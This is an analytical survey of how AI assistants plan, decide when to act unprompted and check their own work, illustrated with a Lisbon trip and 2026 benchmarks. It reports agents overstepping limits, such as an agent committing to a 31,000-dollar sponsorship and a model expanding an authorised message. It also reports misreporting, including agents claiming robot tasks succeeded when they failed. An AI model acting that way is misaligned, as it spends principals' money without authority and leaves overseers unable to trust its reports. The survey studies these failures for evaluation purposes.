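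An assistant that followed only the second condition would serve its principal badly. If the principal decided not to go to the conference in Lisbon, the assistant would have to keep booking flights, because the conference would be neither attended nor impossible to attend. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, by Rao and Georgeff, calls this commitment fanatical and contrasts it with a relativised one, which also depends on the reasons for having the goal. An assistant's goals should be relative to its mandate, so that they lapse when the principal revokes that mandate.

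### How language-model agents plan

Suppose that at noon on Wednesday the airline cancels that evening's flight to Lisbon, where the principal has to give a talk at ten the next morning. How the assistant plans partly determines what happens next.

The simplest method is to choose one step at a time. In ReAct, a widely used version, the model writes brief reasoning before each tool call. The assistant has no written plan to revise, so the cancellation is just the latest thing it has read. It searches for flights and perhaps finds one at six on Thursday morning. This method adapts quickly, but the hotel room and the Wednesday dinner may appear only much earlier in the text, and nothing forces the model to return to them.

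Another method is to write a plan before acting. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish several ways of carrying one out:

- A predefined plan never changes, so the assistant would carry on towards the cancelled flight.
- In sequential planning, the assistant reviews the remaining steps after each result, and could move the dinner as well as the flight.
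- In hierarchical planning, one model divides the trip into parts and gives them to workers. The worker in charge of transport can find a new flight, but someone has to tell the worker in charge of the hotel.
- In search, the system carries out several candidate plans and keeps the one that went best. This suits a simulation better than real life, where the principal would be paying for three tickets.

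An assistant can also hand the problem to an external planner. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a system called LLM+P, in which the language model translates a request into a formal language that gives each action's preconditions and effects, and a conventional planning program then finds the solution. In a related approach, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and external programs check them. After the cancellation, the harness can delete the flight from the list of available actions and run the planner again. The planner may even prove that no remaining option reaches Lisbon by ten. But it uses only the information somebody has entered, so it will not account for a dinner that nobody wrote down.

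Whichever method it uses, a good assistant should revise no more than it has to. When the flight is cancelled, it should drop the intention to take that flight but keep the intention to attend the conference and the arrangement for the weekly meeting. It should reconsider the higher-level plan only if no other route would get the principal there in time, and then ask whether the principal could speak later or by video.

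The means an agent chooses must be admissible as well as effective. Yao recounts a case from March 2026 in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a reasonable means to the end, since sponsors presumably get meetings, but Heyneman could not pay for it. A filter that included the principal's budget would have removed the option before the agent considered it.

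### Checking plans against a formal model

The formal languages that planners use also allow exact tests. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. (2026) gave AI models 50 tasks in ordinary English, such as placing patients in hospital beds that might be dirty or blocked. A checking program used a formal model of each task, which the AI models never saw, to decide whether every action was possible, whether the plan reached the goal, and whether any plan could have reached it.

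In one version of the test, the model had to write out a whole plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. Every model did worse when acting step by step, even though an agent could still plan everything before acting. The best result fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks to 40%, and agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs they rarely checked.

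Ten of the tasks were impossible. In a delivery task, for example, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. Cohen and Levesque's second condition lets an agent drop a goal it believes is impossible, so a sound planner should report this and stop. The models did so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They wrongly reported that a solvable task was impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

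These percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The researchers tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which they chose because the models had no training in long reasoning. The failures also may not have been failures of commitment. An agent that never notices the missing truck still believes the goal is possible, so under Cohen and Levesque's rule it should keep trying. To test the rule, an evaluator would have to tell the agent plainly that the goal was impossible and see whether it stopped.

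### Injected errors and separate scores

An agent may also need to change its approach to complete a task. Upreti and colleagues propose testing whether it does so by inserting syntax, capability and semantic errors into the results that its tools return. The evaluator checks whether the agent responds differently depending on the type of error and whether it revises its plan.

When the assistant tries to rebook the Lisbon flight, a syntax error might be a message that the date is in the wrong format. The assistant should correct the date and try again. A capability error might be a message that the website can't change tickets bought through an agency. Trying again won't help, so the assistant should contact the agency. A semantic error might be a list of flights for the wrong Thursday. Semantic errors are the hardest to handle because the tool appears to have worked.

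One possible score is how often the agent follows a failed approach with a different one. This would catch an assistant that submits the same form nine times, but it would also reward one that abandons an airline's website because of a misplaced hyphen it could have corrected. The score therefore needs to account for the type of error. Upreti and colleagues leave building a benchmark to later work, so there are no results yet. They mention an existing test, Hell or High Water, that injects external failures, but it scores only whether the agent eventually completes the task.

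Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, do have results, from 1,451 trajectories in which 15 models handled simulated bank customers' requests. They score seven operations separately, giving 0 for a failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for full success, then average the scores and convert them to a scale of 0 to 100. Recovery counts only when something has gone wrong and the agent has had a chance to correct it. Four of the operations bear directly on planning:

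| Operation | Range across 15 models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal interpretation | 62.6–81.1 | 77.1 | 81.1 |
| Planning | 65.2–84.3 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Progress monitoring | 53.0–83.3 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| Recovery | 36.4–69.4 | 37.9 | 69.4 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same planning score, but Opus 5 is much better at recovering from errors. A principal might never notice the difference if nothing disrupted their plans, for example if their flights always left on time. An overall success rate would not show where the models differ, which is a good reason to score planning and error recovery separately.

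The scores cover only banking, and an automated AI process did the labelling without independent human checks. The planning score measures only whether the agent's actions come in an order that respects dependencies and constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity before blocking a card. An agent with no plan could therefore score well by choosing a sensible action each time.

Upreti and colleagues report results from TRIP-Bench, a February 2026 benchmark whose tasks can involve 15 turns of conversation with a user and more than 150 tool calls. Models succeeded on at most 50% of the easier tasks and less than 10% of the tasks in the hardest sets. Models have improved a good deal since then. Like most benchmarks with long tasks, TRIP-Bench scores the final result, so a failure could come from poor memory or a misread request as easily as from a bad plan.

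### Whether a written plan guides action

An agent may write an excellent plan and then ignore it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans may not determine what they do, and may instead be plausible justifications. If so, a principal who approves a plan for the Lisbon trip has little assurance that the agent will follow it.

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents kept to their own plans. Three open-weight models each wrote a plan, which stayed in the model's context while it worked one step at a time. On simulated household tasks, website tasks and software repairs, agents carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of trajectories, even though the check allowed extra actions between steps. The rates were higher on a fourth set of tasks, also on websites. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of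 plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

Writing the plan also made little difference to success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one, and it did slightly worse on software repairs with a plan. When the harness enforced a hierarchical plan by handing out its parts in order, success on the household tasks rose to 84%. It seems that a plan can be useful even if the agent follows it reliably only when the software enforces it.

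However, an agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. An assistant that skips "check in for the Wednesday flight" after the airline has cancelled it would fail Oota and colleagues' check. The check is also a rough measure. Two people who judged a sample of the trajectories had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. People evidently find it hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan.

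A more direct method is to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes. *From Plan to Action* (2026) did this with programming agents built on four models. The researchers removed the plan, deleted or added stages, changed their order, or repeated the plan periodically as a reminder. The agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so they were evidently not just ignoring it. But the researchers supplied the plans in the agents' instructions, and a model might follow a plan it is given without following one it writes itself.

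Guo and colleagues edited agents' own text, including one faulty piece of planning. Correcting it changed neither the next tool call nor the final score in either of the two completed attempts. This is weak evidence because the procedure left the pending tool call unchanged, so the correction could only have affected later steps, when it may have been too late to help.

In a better experiment, the assistant would write its own plan for Lisbon, and the experimenters would then replace one hotel with an equally good one. They should make the edit before the assistant starts booking, and a control group should receive a plan with the same content in different words. If the assistant books whichever hotel is in the plan, the plan is guiding it. The hotels have to be equally good because a capable assistant might notice a bad one and correct it, which would look like ignoring the plan.

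Researchers can also look for plans inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible words for the end of that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word's representation, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. This is good evidence that a model can represent a later step in advance and use it to shape the steps before it. But the plan covered only one line of verse, while arranging a trip to Lisbon involves dozens of tool calls and perhaps several separate runs.

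*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replayed the same sequence of actions and results from longer tasks with and without the agent's plan in the earlier text, and compared the model's internal activity at each later step. The plan's influence faded quickly. But removing a plan also shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after it, so this method can't isolate the effect of the plan's content. The paper recommends repeating the comparison with shuffled plans and with filler of the same length.

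### Coverage of Bratman's norms

Existing tests cover consistency best, at least within a single task. A formal checker can detect every action that conflicts with the state of the world, and Guo and colleagues' planning score penalises actions that break a constraint. Conflicts between tasks receive much less attention. The Lisbon trip clashes with a weekly meeting from another part of the principal's life, which a separate run of the assistant may be managing. To test whether the assistant notices the clash, an evaluator would have to give it both plans.

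Tests of whether a plan reaches its goal cover part of means-end coherence, but they often require the whole plan at the start. Bratman's norm allows an agent to leave details open until they matter. For example, an assistant that hasn't chosen an airport transfer three months before a conference hasn't violated this norm. An evaluator could instead give each missing detail a deadline and check whether the assistant has filled it in by then.

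Stability is the least well tested. Tests with impossible tasks and injected errors measure whether an agent changes its plan when it should, but an agent that changed its plan for the slightest reason could pass both. Checking the order of planned steps instead counts justified revisions as failures.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the stability of plans more directly in 1991. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earned points by filling holes while new opportunities kept appearing. They compared bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones, which reconsidered constantly. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed fast. An evaluator could test an assistant similarly by cancelling its principal's flight in one run and offering a flight €20 cheaper in another. The assistant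 should rebook in the first run. In the second, it should probably keep the original ticket if a dinner has already been arranged around the arrival time.

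## Anticipating needs and deciding when to act

Tests of planning usually give the agent a task, but an assistant with a standing mandate often has to work out whether there is one. For example, a conference in Lisbon might accept the principal's paper at two in the morning. Without being asked, the assistant has to predict that the principal will need a flight, judge whether now is the time to address it, and choose between acting, asking, waiting and staying silent.

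An assistant can be good at predicting what a person needs, choosing when to act, or choosing what to do, and still be bad at the other two. For example, it may correctly predict that the person needs a flight but call them at two in the morning to discuss fares. Or it may wait until breakfast but then buy a non-refundable ticket when a message would have been enough.

### Commanded, triggered and proactive behaviour

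Ferreira sorts an assistant's behaviour by what caused it. Commanded behaviour serves a current instruction from someone with authority over the assistant. Triggered behaviour follows automatically from a fixed condition, as when a thermostat switches on the heating. Proactive behaviour happens without a current instruction, because the assistant judged that the situation called for a decision now. If the principal says "send the report", and the assistant sends it and also points out a clash in the diary, sending the report is commanded and pointing out the clash is proactive.

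A timer can lead to either triggered or proactive behaviour. If it prompts the assistant every hour to look through the inbox and decide whether anything matters, whatever the assistant then does is proactive. If it sends the same "time to stand up" message every hour, the message is triggered, because whoever wrote the rule already decided whether, when and how to act.

An evaluator can try to tell the two apart by repeating an event in different circumstances. A proactive reminder to leave for the airport should come earlier when the roads are icy, and shouldn't come at all if the airline has cancelled the flight. But a programmer could write rules for ice and cancellations too. Ferreira therefore also requires the assistant to weigh how much a situation matters instead of checking it against fixed conditions. This weighing is hard to observe from outside, since an assistant with a long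 enough list of rules could pass any short test. The best evidence would come from circumstances nobody is likely to have written a rule for.

### Predicting what someone will do next

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction as a separate ability. A smartphone manufacturer recorded how 90 people used their phones in March and April 2024, and asked them to write down what they were trying to do when they switched apps. An intention might be to order a latte without ice through a particular delivery app. A model has to predict a person's next intention from their earlier intentions, the time and a profile based on their past behaviour.

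Yan and colleagues used language models to generate many more sequences of this kind, which brought the total to 72,511 intentions. Training small open models on the data improved their predictions of future intentions by about 10 percentage points and their ability to work out a current intention from taps and swipes by 32 points. Predicting future intentions was apparently harder to learn than identifying current ones.

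The 90 participants stated their own intentions, so the real part of the data doesn't depend on a researcher's guess about what they wanted. But people can need help with things they don't intend to do. Someone who has forgotten that their passport expires before a trip needs help badly, yet has no intention of renewing it. An assistant trained only to predict what people do next would be better at anticipating the latte they order every morning, which they can manage without help, than at noticing that they need to renew the passport.

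### The interruption threshold

If the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the principal wants help with the flight, whether it should speak up also depends on how annoying a needless interruption would be and how much the help would be worth. The classic treatment is Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which is about interfaces where either the person or the program can take the initiative. It treats the choice as a decision under uncertainty about what the user wants.

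Let *p* be the probability that the principal wants the help. Let *B* be the benefit of giving wanted help instead of staying silent, and *C* the cost of interrupting when the principal doesn't want it. Compared with silence, acting has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is above zero, and the assistant should act, when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a useful interruption gains the user 7 points and a needless one loses them 3. The threshold for speaking is then a 3 / (7 + 3) = 0.3 probability that the interruption is useful. At a probability of 0.4, the expected gain from speaking is (0.4 × 7) − (0.6 × 3) = 1, so the assistant should speak. At 0.2 it is −1, so the assistant should stay quiet. At exactly 0.3, seven out of ten interruptions are needless on average, but the 21 points they lose are offset by the 21 gained from the three useful ones.

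The same calculation applies to asking first. Suppose a question brings a benefit of only 5 when the principal wants help, because they have to stop and answer it, but a loss of only 1 when they don't want help.

| Probability that help is wanted | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of silence | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Ask |
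| 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 | Act |

With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent below about 0.17, ask between 0.17 and 0.5, and act above 0.5. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.3 to 0.5.

Waiting makes sense when an interruption will soon do less harm. According to Ferreira, experiments by Iqbal and Bailey showed that holding notifications until a break between tasks can reduce frustration and speed up people's reactions. If an interruption does 3 units of harm during a talk but only 1 in the coffee break afterwards, the threshold for speaking falls from 0.3 to 0.125. An assistant that puts the probability at 0.2 should stay quiet during the talk and speak in the break, provided the fare will still be available then.

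The rule is only as reliable as its three numerical inputs. A principal is unlikely to know how disruptive an interruption is to them, though an assistant could roughly estimate this from how often they dismiss its offers. The tenth interruption of the morning is also surely worse than the first, but if a separate run handles each event and has no record of the others, every run will treat its own interruption as the first.

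### The activation gate

The threshold rule judges one offer at a time, while an assistant with a standing mandate has many commitments, most of them dormant at any given moment. Ferreira builds on the earlier research with an "activation gate". The assistant estimates a readiness λ for each commitment that the situation calls on, meaning how strongly that commitment presses to surface now. It then compares every readiness with a single bar, ϑ. Commitment *i* gets through if

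λ*ᵢ* > ϑ

The threshold for acting is higher when a situation is risky, sensitive or uncertain, when an interruption would be disruptive, and when the assistant is close to the limits of its authority. It is lower when something is urgent or when doing nothing could cause harm. If several commitments meet the threshold, the assistant acts on the one that the situation calls for most, taking account of its priority.

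In Ferreira's example, an assistant receives three things at about the same time: a serious warning from its user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at school, and a health alert that the user has been sitting still for hours. With invented readiness values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively and a threshold of 0.6, the assistant delivers only the warning immediately. The health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the school messages later. If the messages instead reported that one of the children was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and a colleague could deal with the warning.

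Passing the gate only means that the assistant now decides what to do. Suppose it has permission to listen to the principal's conversations, and it hears the principal agree to send a colleague a revised report by Friday. The assistant has received no instruction, but the promise bears on its standing commitment to protect the principal's obligations, which is enough to pass the gate. The assistant notes the deadline, sees that Friday is already full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline from what it heard. It leaves the sending to the principal because it may not send messages without confirmation. The principal is still talking, so the assistant waits for a natural break before mentioning any of this, and the waiting counts as proactive along with the other steps.

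Ferreira lists what should affect the readiness and the bar but gives no formulas for them, so two engineers could follow the theory and still build very different gates. Horvitz's rule is easier to test because it makes a definite prediction once someone supplies the numbers.

The single bar also causes a problem that the older rule avoids. Suppose the principal hears about the Friday deadline in a tense meeting, where an interruption would be very unwelcome. That raises the bar, perhaps so far that the assistant never starts deciding what to do. It can still remember the promise, since it keeps taking in information below the bar, but it won't set aside time for the report, even though a calendar entry would disturb nobody. Ferreira also counts the cost of interruption later, when the assistant chooses what to do, which seems the better place for it. If the assistant compared options, each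 with its own cost, it could work quietly and speak later.

Ferreira acknowledges that an exaggerated claim of urgency in a message could lower an assistant's threshold for acting. Fraudsters could exploit this, since anyone who can write to the principal can type "URGENT". An assistant should therefore estimate urgency from something the sender doesn't control, such as the date on an actual booking.

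### Restraint as a choice

An assistant that says nothing may have decided to wait, judged that there was nothing to decide, or missed the email altogether. Only the first is restraint, but the principal sees the same silence in all three cases.

Ferreira includes waiting, monitoring and doing nothing among the options at every decision, alongside actions such as booking and messaging, and the assistant picks whichever has the highest value. The log records both decisions to hold back and cases where no option met the threshold, so an auditor can tell them apart. Under a related condition, if two permitted behaviours both meet the need adequately, the assistant should never value the one with the larger "footprint" more highly. Footprint covers the changes a behaviour makes, the resources it uses, how hard it is to undo and the work it leaves for others. For example, if a reminder would get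 the passport renewed, the assistant has no reason to fill in the form, book the photographer and clear a day in the principal's calendar.

A log is reliable only if the assistant or its harness records decisions honestly. An evaluator can test whether silence was restraint without relying on the log, by giving the assistant two nearly identical cases. In the first, the principal's partner has already booked both seats to Lisbon, and the confirmation is in the mailbox. In the second, the confirmation is missing. An assistant that speaks up only in the second case was exercising restraint in the first, while one that stays silent in both probably never noticed the trip.

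### Tests in which there is always something to do

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, October 2025) introduced PROBE, an early attempt to measure the whole process of finding a problem and solving it without being asked. PROBE has 1,000 generated cases about imaginary office workers. Each case includes about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents, which contain one "bottleneck", such as a document that somebody has failed to deliver. The model has to find the relevant documents, describe the bottleneck, and pick the one right action from about 25, along with details such as the recipient.

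The best models at the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40%. The most common mistake was misidentifying the root cause, which occurred in about 74% of failures to describe the bottleneck. When models identified the problem correctly, they chose the wrong type of action only about a tenth of the time, though they often left out important details. The task isn't easy for people either. Three annotators averaged 67% on choosing the action, even after Pasternak and colleagues had removed the irrelevant documents and summarised the rest.

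Every PROBE case contains a problem, so staying silent is never the correct response. A high score would show that an assistant can find real problems, which is valuable, but the same assistant might also report problems where there are none. Pasternak and colleagues say that working out when to act remains unsolved.

ProActEval, from *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, May 2026), tests whether an assistant can anticipate a user's questions within a conversation. It has 200 scenarios, each with a list of facts and a hidden sequence of questions that a simulated user will ask. Some questions can be predicted from earlier ones. In one scenario, a young analyst who has just received their first pay cheque asks how much their employer adds to pension contributions. The analyst will probably also want to know how to join the scheme, so a good assistant will explain that too.

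Hu and colleagues also built an assistant, ProAct, that prepares for likely questions while the user is away. It scores each predicted need on relevance, timeliness, how little information it already has and how much a search would add. It researches needs that average at least 60 out of 100, then decides whether to tell the user at once, save the result for a later reply or just store it. For example, if the user has scheduled a project review for tomorrow, preparing slides scores 95, 95, 80 and 90. The average is 90, so ProAct would start on them.

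ProAct reduced the average number of turns needed to cover all the essential questions to 6.91, from 8.11 when the agent did nothing between messages. It anticipated about 43% of the predictable needs. The gain came from the predictions, because background searching without them only reduced the average to 8.04. The extra work used about 112,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per scenario. More searching helped ProAct anticipate more needs but didn't reliably shorten the conversations further.

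None of the benchmark's seven main measures counts unnecessary help. The analyst's scenario has 28 facts, and an assistant that recited all of them in its first reply would cover every question in one turn and score very well on speed, coverage and accuracy, even though the analyst would have to read them all. ProAct has a filter against low-value interruptions, but these measures can't show whether it works.

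### Tests in which silence can be right

In PARE-Bench, the assistant may act only if a simulated user accepts its proposal. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a simulated phone on which a language model plays the user, moving from screen to screen as a person would. The assistant watches and can read information, wait, or propose something. For example, if the user is halfway through a shopping list and a flatmate texts that they are out of soap, the assistant might offer to add soap.

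Across 143 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, each completing about 42%. Claude made proposals less often than Gemini (in 12.8% of turns versus 19.1%), but the user accepted more of them (78% versus 67%). Neither model completed tasks consistently. Claude completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 18% all four times.

A common mistake was offering help too soon. The user sees only the first few words of a new email, while the assistant can read all of it. An assistant that immediately offers to schedule a meeting mentioned in the email has identified the need correctly, but the user doesn't yet know what the offer refers to. Waiting for the user to open the email would often have avoided this problem. Users ignored about 18% of Claude's proposals and looked for themselves, compared with 75% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

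*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests restraint more directly. It uses 50 imaginary people and 400 scenarios that unfold one event at a time. Each scenario contains a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional opportunity. The model sees the events up to some point, which may be too early or too late to help. The model can search the person's files and databases, and then either responds once or does nothing. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and accepted silence when help wasn't warranted.

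Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses accepted, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. Models more often did too much than too little. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. Among the rejected responses that were well timed, about half of the reminders gave too little help, and three-quarters of the actions with outside effects went too far. In one scenario, the person had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request, and the annotator rejected its response.

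Credit for silence changes the ranking. The following figures, calculated from Pei and colleagues' results, are shares of all of a model's responses.

| Model | Accepted interventions | Accepted silences | Total accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1% | 22.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.8% | 25.0% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 62.5% | 2.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 3.8% | 55.8% |

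If silence earned no credit, Grok 4.7 would rank first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would fall behind the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before each accepted silence and 14.7 before each accepted intervention, so it had usually investigated thoroughly before deciding not to act.

How much credit restrained models get depends on how many of the chosen moments call for silence, and Pei and colleagues warn that their scenarios don't reflect how often each need arises in everyday life. Moments when an assistant should do nothing are probably much more common in real life, which would favour the restrained models even more.

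### Who decides what counts as a need

The four benchmarks give different people, or programs, the authority to say what help was wanted.

| Benchmark | Who decides | Unwanted help | Correct silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROBE, Pasternak and colleagues | The program that wrote the case | A wrong action scores zero, like no action | Never arises |
| PARE-Bench, Nathani and colleagues | A simulated user | Lowers the acceptance rate | No direct credit, but keeps the proposal rate low |
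| ProActEval, Hu and colleagues | A script, with a language model as judge | Not counted in the main measures | No credit |
| HALO, Pei and colleagues | Human annotators | Counts as a rejected response | Counts as an accepted response |

None of them collects judgements from real principals about their own lives. HALO comes closest to human judgement, but its annotators judged on behalf of imaginary people. Each response got one verdict, so we can't tell how often annotators would have disagreed. The annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues accept that some users might welcome help that others would find intrusive. Ferreira describes another benchmark, ProAgentBench, that draws on real computer sessions and scores the decision to help separately from the help itself. On this benchmark, long-term memory improved the timing of help.

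A high acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose one assistant makes 10 proposals and its principal accepts 9, while another makes 20 and has 14 accepted. With a benefit of 7 and a cost of 3, as before, the totals are:

- 10 proposals, 90% accepted: (9 × 7) − (1 × 3) = 60
- 20 proposals, 70% accepted: (14 × 7) − (6 × 3) = 80

The assistant with the lower acceptance rate did more good. If each needless interruption subtracted 15, the cautious assistant would be far better, with a total of 48 against 8. The same point applies to HALO's finding that models do too much, because HALO counts a rejected reminder and a rejected payment as one failure each, although most people would mind the payment more. A benchmark can't establish how much initiative is right without specifying how much harm each mistake does, and that varies from one principal to another.

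### Needs that the assistant creates

Suppose an assistant books a flight to Lisbon with a 35-minute connection in Madrid, and the principal misses the connection. The assistant finds another flight within seconds, and the principal gratefully accepts it. By Ferreira's definition, the assistant's offer is proactive because it is timely and nobody asked for it. A simulated user like the one in PARE-Bench, who can't see what the assistant does in the background, would probably accept the offer too.

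Suppose the principal loses 30 points by missing the connection and recovers 20 through the quick rebooking. An evaluator who scores only the rebooking will record a gain of 20, although the assistant has left the principal 10 points worse off over the whole trip. The evaluator can detect this by measuring agency loss at the original booking, when a better authorised connection was available. There is no agency loss at the rebooking, because it was the best choice by then.

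HALO can't detect needs that an assistant helped to create, because it resets the simulation before each test, so one response never affects a later one. Nathani and colleagues argue that evaluation has to be interactive because an assistant's behaviour affects its user's. An evaluator could go further and run the same month twice, once with the assistant and once without. Any need that appears only in the run with the assistant is one the assistant helped to create.

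Not every need an assistant creates is suspect. Booking any flight creates a need to check in, which the principal won't mind. An assistant is better judged by whether its principal ends up better off than they would have been without it. By other measures, an assistant could look more helpful by making its principal's life more complicated, even if no one intended it. For example, a system trained on accepted offers of help might learn to book tight connections because they lead to more accepted offers.

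### What the principal wants now and overall

In January, the principal tells the assistant that they want to keep Sundays for their children. In June, the principal types "book the Sunday morning flight". The flight is what they want now, but it conflicts with what they said they wanted overall.

If the principal recorded free Sundays as a firm limit in the mandate, the message can't override it, but if it was only a preference, the instruction takes precedence. Ferreira says that the assistant should consider this kind of tension when assessing the situation, and may then choose to ask. A short question ("That's a Sunday. Book it anyway?") takes little time and leaves the decision with the principal, though asking again after they have said yes would be nagging.

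Quietly booking the Saturday flight instead would assume that the assistant knows what the principal really wants. People are allowed to change their minds, and what the principal wanted in January is no more real than what they want in June. The best reason for asking is that the assistant can't tell from the message alone whether the change is a lapse or a considered exception.

The same conflict arises when an assistant stays silent. A principal absorbed in a film doesn't want to hear about online check-in, but will be annoyed tomorrow if they end up in a middle seat. An acceptance rate measures only the reaction at the time. An evaluator could measure both reactions by asking the principal to judge the assistant's decision immediately and again a week later. An assistant that did well on the first judgment and badly on the second would be pleasant but not very helpful. The opposite result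 might mean that the assistant decided wisely, or just that people forgive old interruptions.

### Whether an agent needs initiative

Wooldridge and Jennings included initiative in their weak notion of agency, so a system that only follows commands doesn't meet it. Most other accounts don't require initiative. The causal test doesn't depend on who started the task, and Bratman's norms apply to a plan whether the agent was told to pursue it or thought of it independently. Under Anthropic's definition, an agent's work is expected to begin with a command or a discussion.

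Ferreira separates the minimum for being an agent from what makes agency "complete". The minimum has five parts: standing intentions, perception of the situation, some weighing of what matters, choice within limits, and revision in response to feedback. A coding agent that starts only when a developer gives it a task can have all five. A chat assistant with tools and memory that never speaks first can also meet the minimum, but barely. A chatbot without memory fails because it has nothing beyond the current message against which to weigh what matters. The coding agent and the chat assistant can't decide for themselves whether and when to begin, an ability Ferreira counts as part of complete agency.

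This division seems better because it fits ordinary cases. A soldier who acts only on orders still acts, and may carry them out with great skill and judgement. But a principal who says "take care of my travel and calendar" has asked for more than obedience. If they have to remember the passport, the check-in and the Friday report and tell the assistant about each one, they are still doing much of the work they wanted to hand over. That job therefore requires initiative, and the principal can decide how much.

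## Self-monitoring and self-control

An assistant that acts without being asked has to catch many of its own mistakes, because its principal may not know that it has done anything. Suppose it pays for a flight to Lisbon while its principal is asleep, and the airline takes the money but never issues a ticket. If the assistant doesn't check the booking afterward, the principal may discover the problem at the airport.

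Self-monitoring means tracking one's own progress, errors and limits. It is useful only if the results change what the agent does. For example, it is useless if an assistant writes "ticket not confirmed" in its notes and then tells the principal that everything is booked.

### Two levels

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out the standard model of self-monitoring and self-control in 1990, in work on human memory. They distinguished an object level, which does the task, from a meta-level, which monitors the object level and intervenes to control it. A student memorising Portuguese vocabulary is working at the object level. Judging that they have learned the word for "ticket" but not the word for "luggage" is monitoring, and spending ten more minutes on "luggage" is control. Either can fail without the other. The student may misjudge which words they know, or may realise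 that they haven't learned "luggage" and close the book anyway.

Upreti and colleagues argue that current designs for AI agents usually lack the upper level. Loops in which an agent criticises its work and retries come closest, but they tend to correct one answer rather than the whole run. An assistant booking a flight to Lisbon might spend an hour fixing rejected payment forms without noticing that the airline doesn't fly there.

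Self-monitoring doesn't require introspection, which is access to one's own internal states. For example, an assistant can check an airline's records to find out whether its booking failed. Self-monitoring doesn't require consciousness either. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained very simple agents to coordinate by exchanging symbols. Each agent also received an echo of its own messages and learned to detect when the echo didn't match what it had meant to send. Wu and Xiao don't claim that the agents experienced anything. An assistant isn't controlling itself when an outside monitor stops it, such as when a bank's fraud department blocks its payment.

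### How assistants check their work

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a bet of points on its answer. The harness can then refer anything below a threshold to the principal. In self-critique, the model rereads its work, lists the faults and tries again. A progress record, such as a checklist of the trip's parts, shows what remains before the model reports the job finished. The harness can also make the model check the result of each action, for instance by opening the bookings page after paying. A separate model can also review the work.

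Checking the state of the environment seems the most trustworthy of these, because it doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment. Agents often skip it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to Amazon and received a forged message saying the request had succeeded. It reported the task complete without checking the order.

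Agents also overlook evidence they already have. *RUIBench* (2026) describes tests in which two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, operated robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%, mostly without looking again. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced false claims only slightly. A task can fail even when each action runs as commanded, for example when a gripper closes and lifts but leaves the cup on the table.

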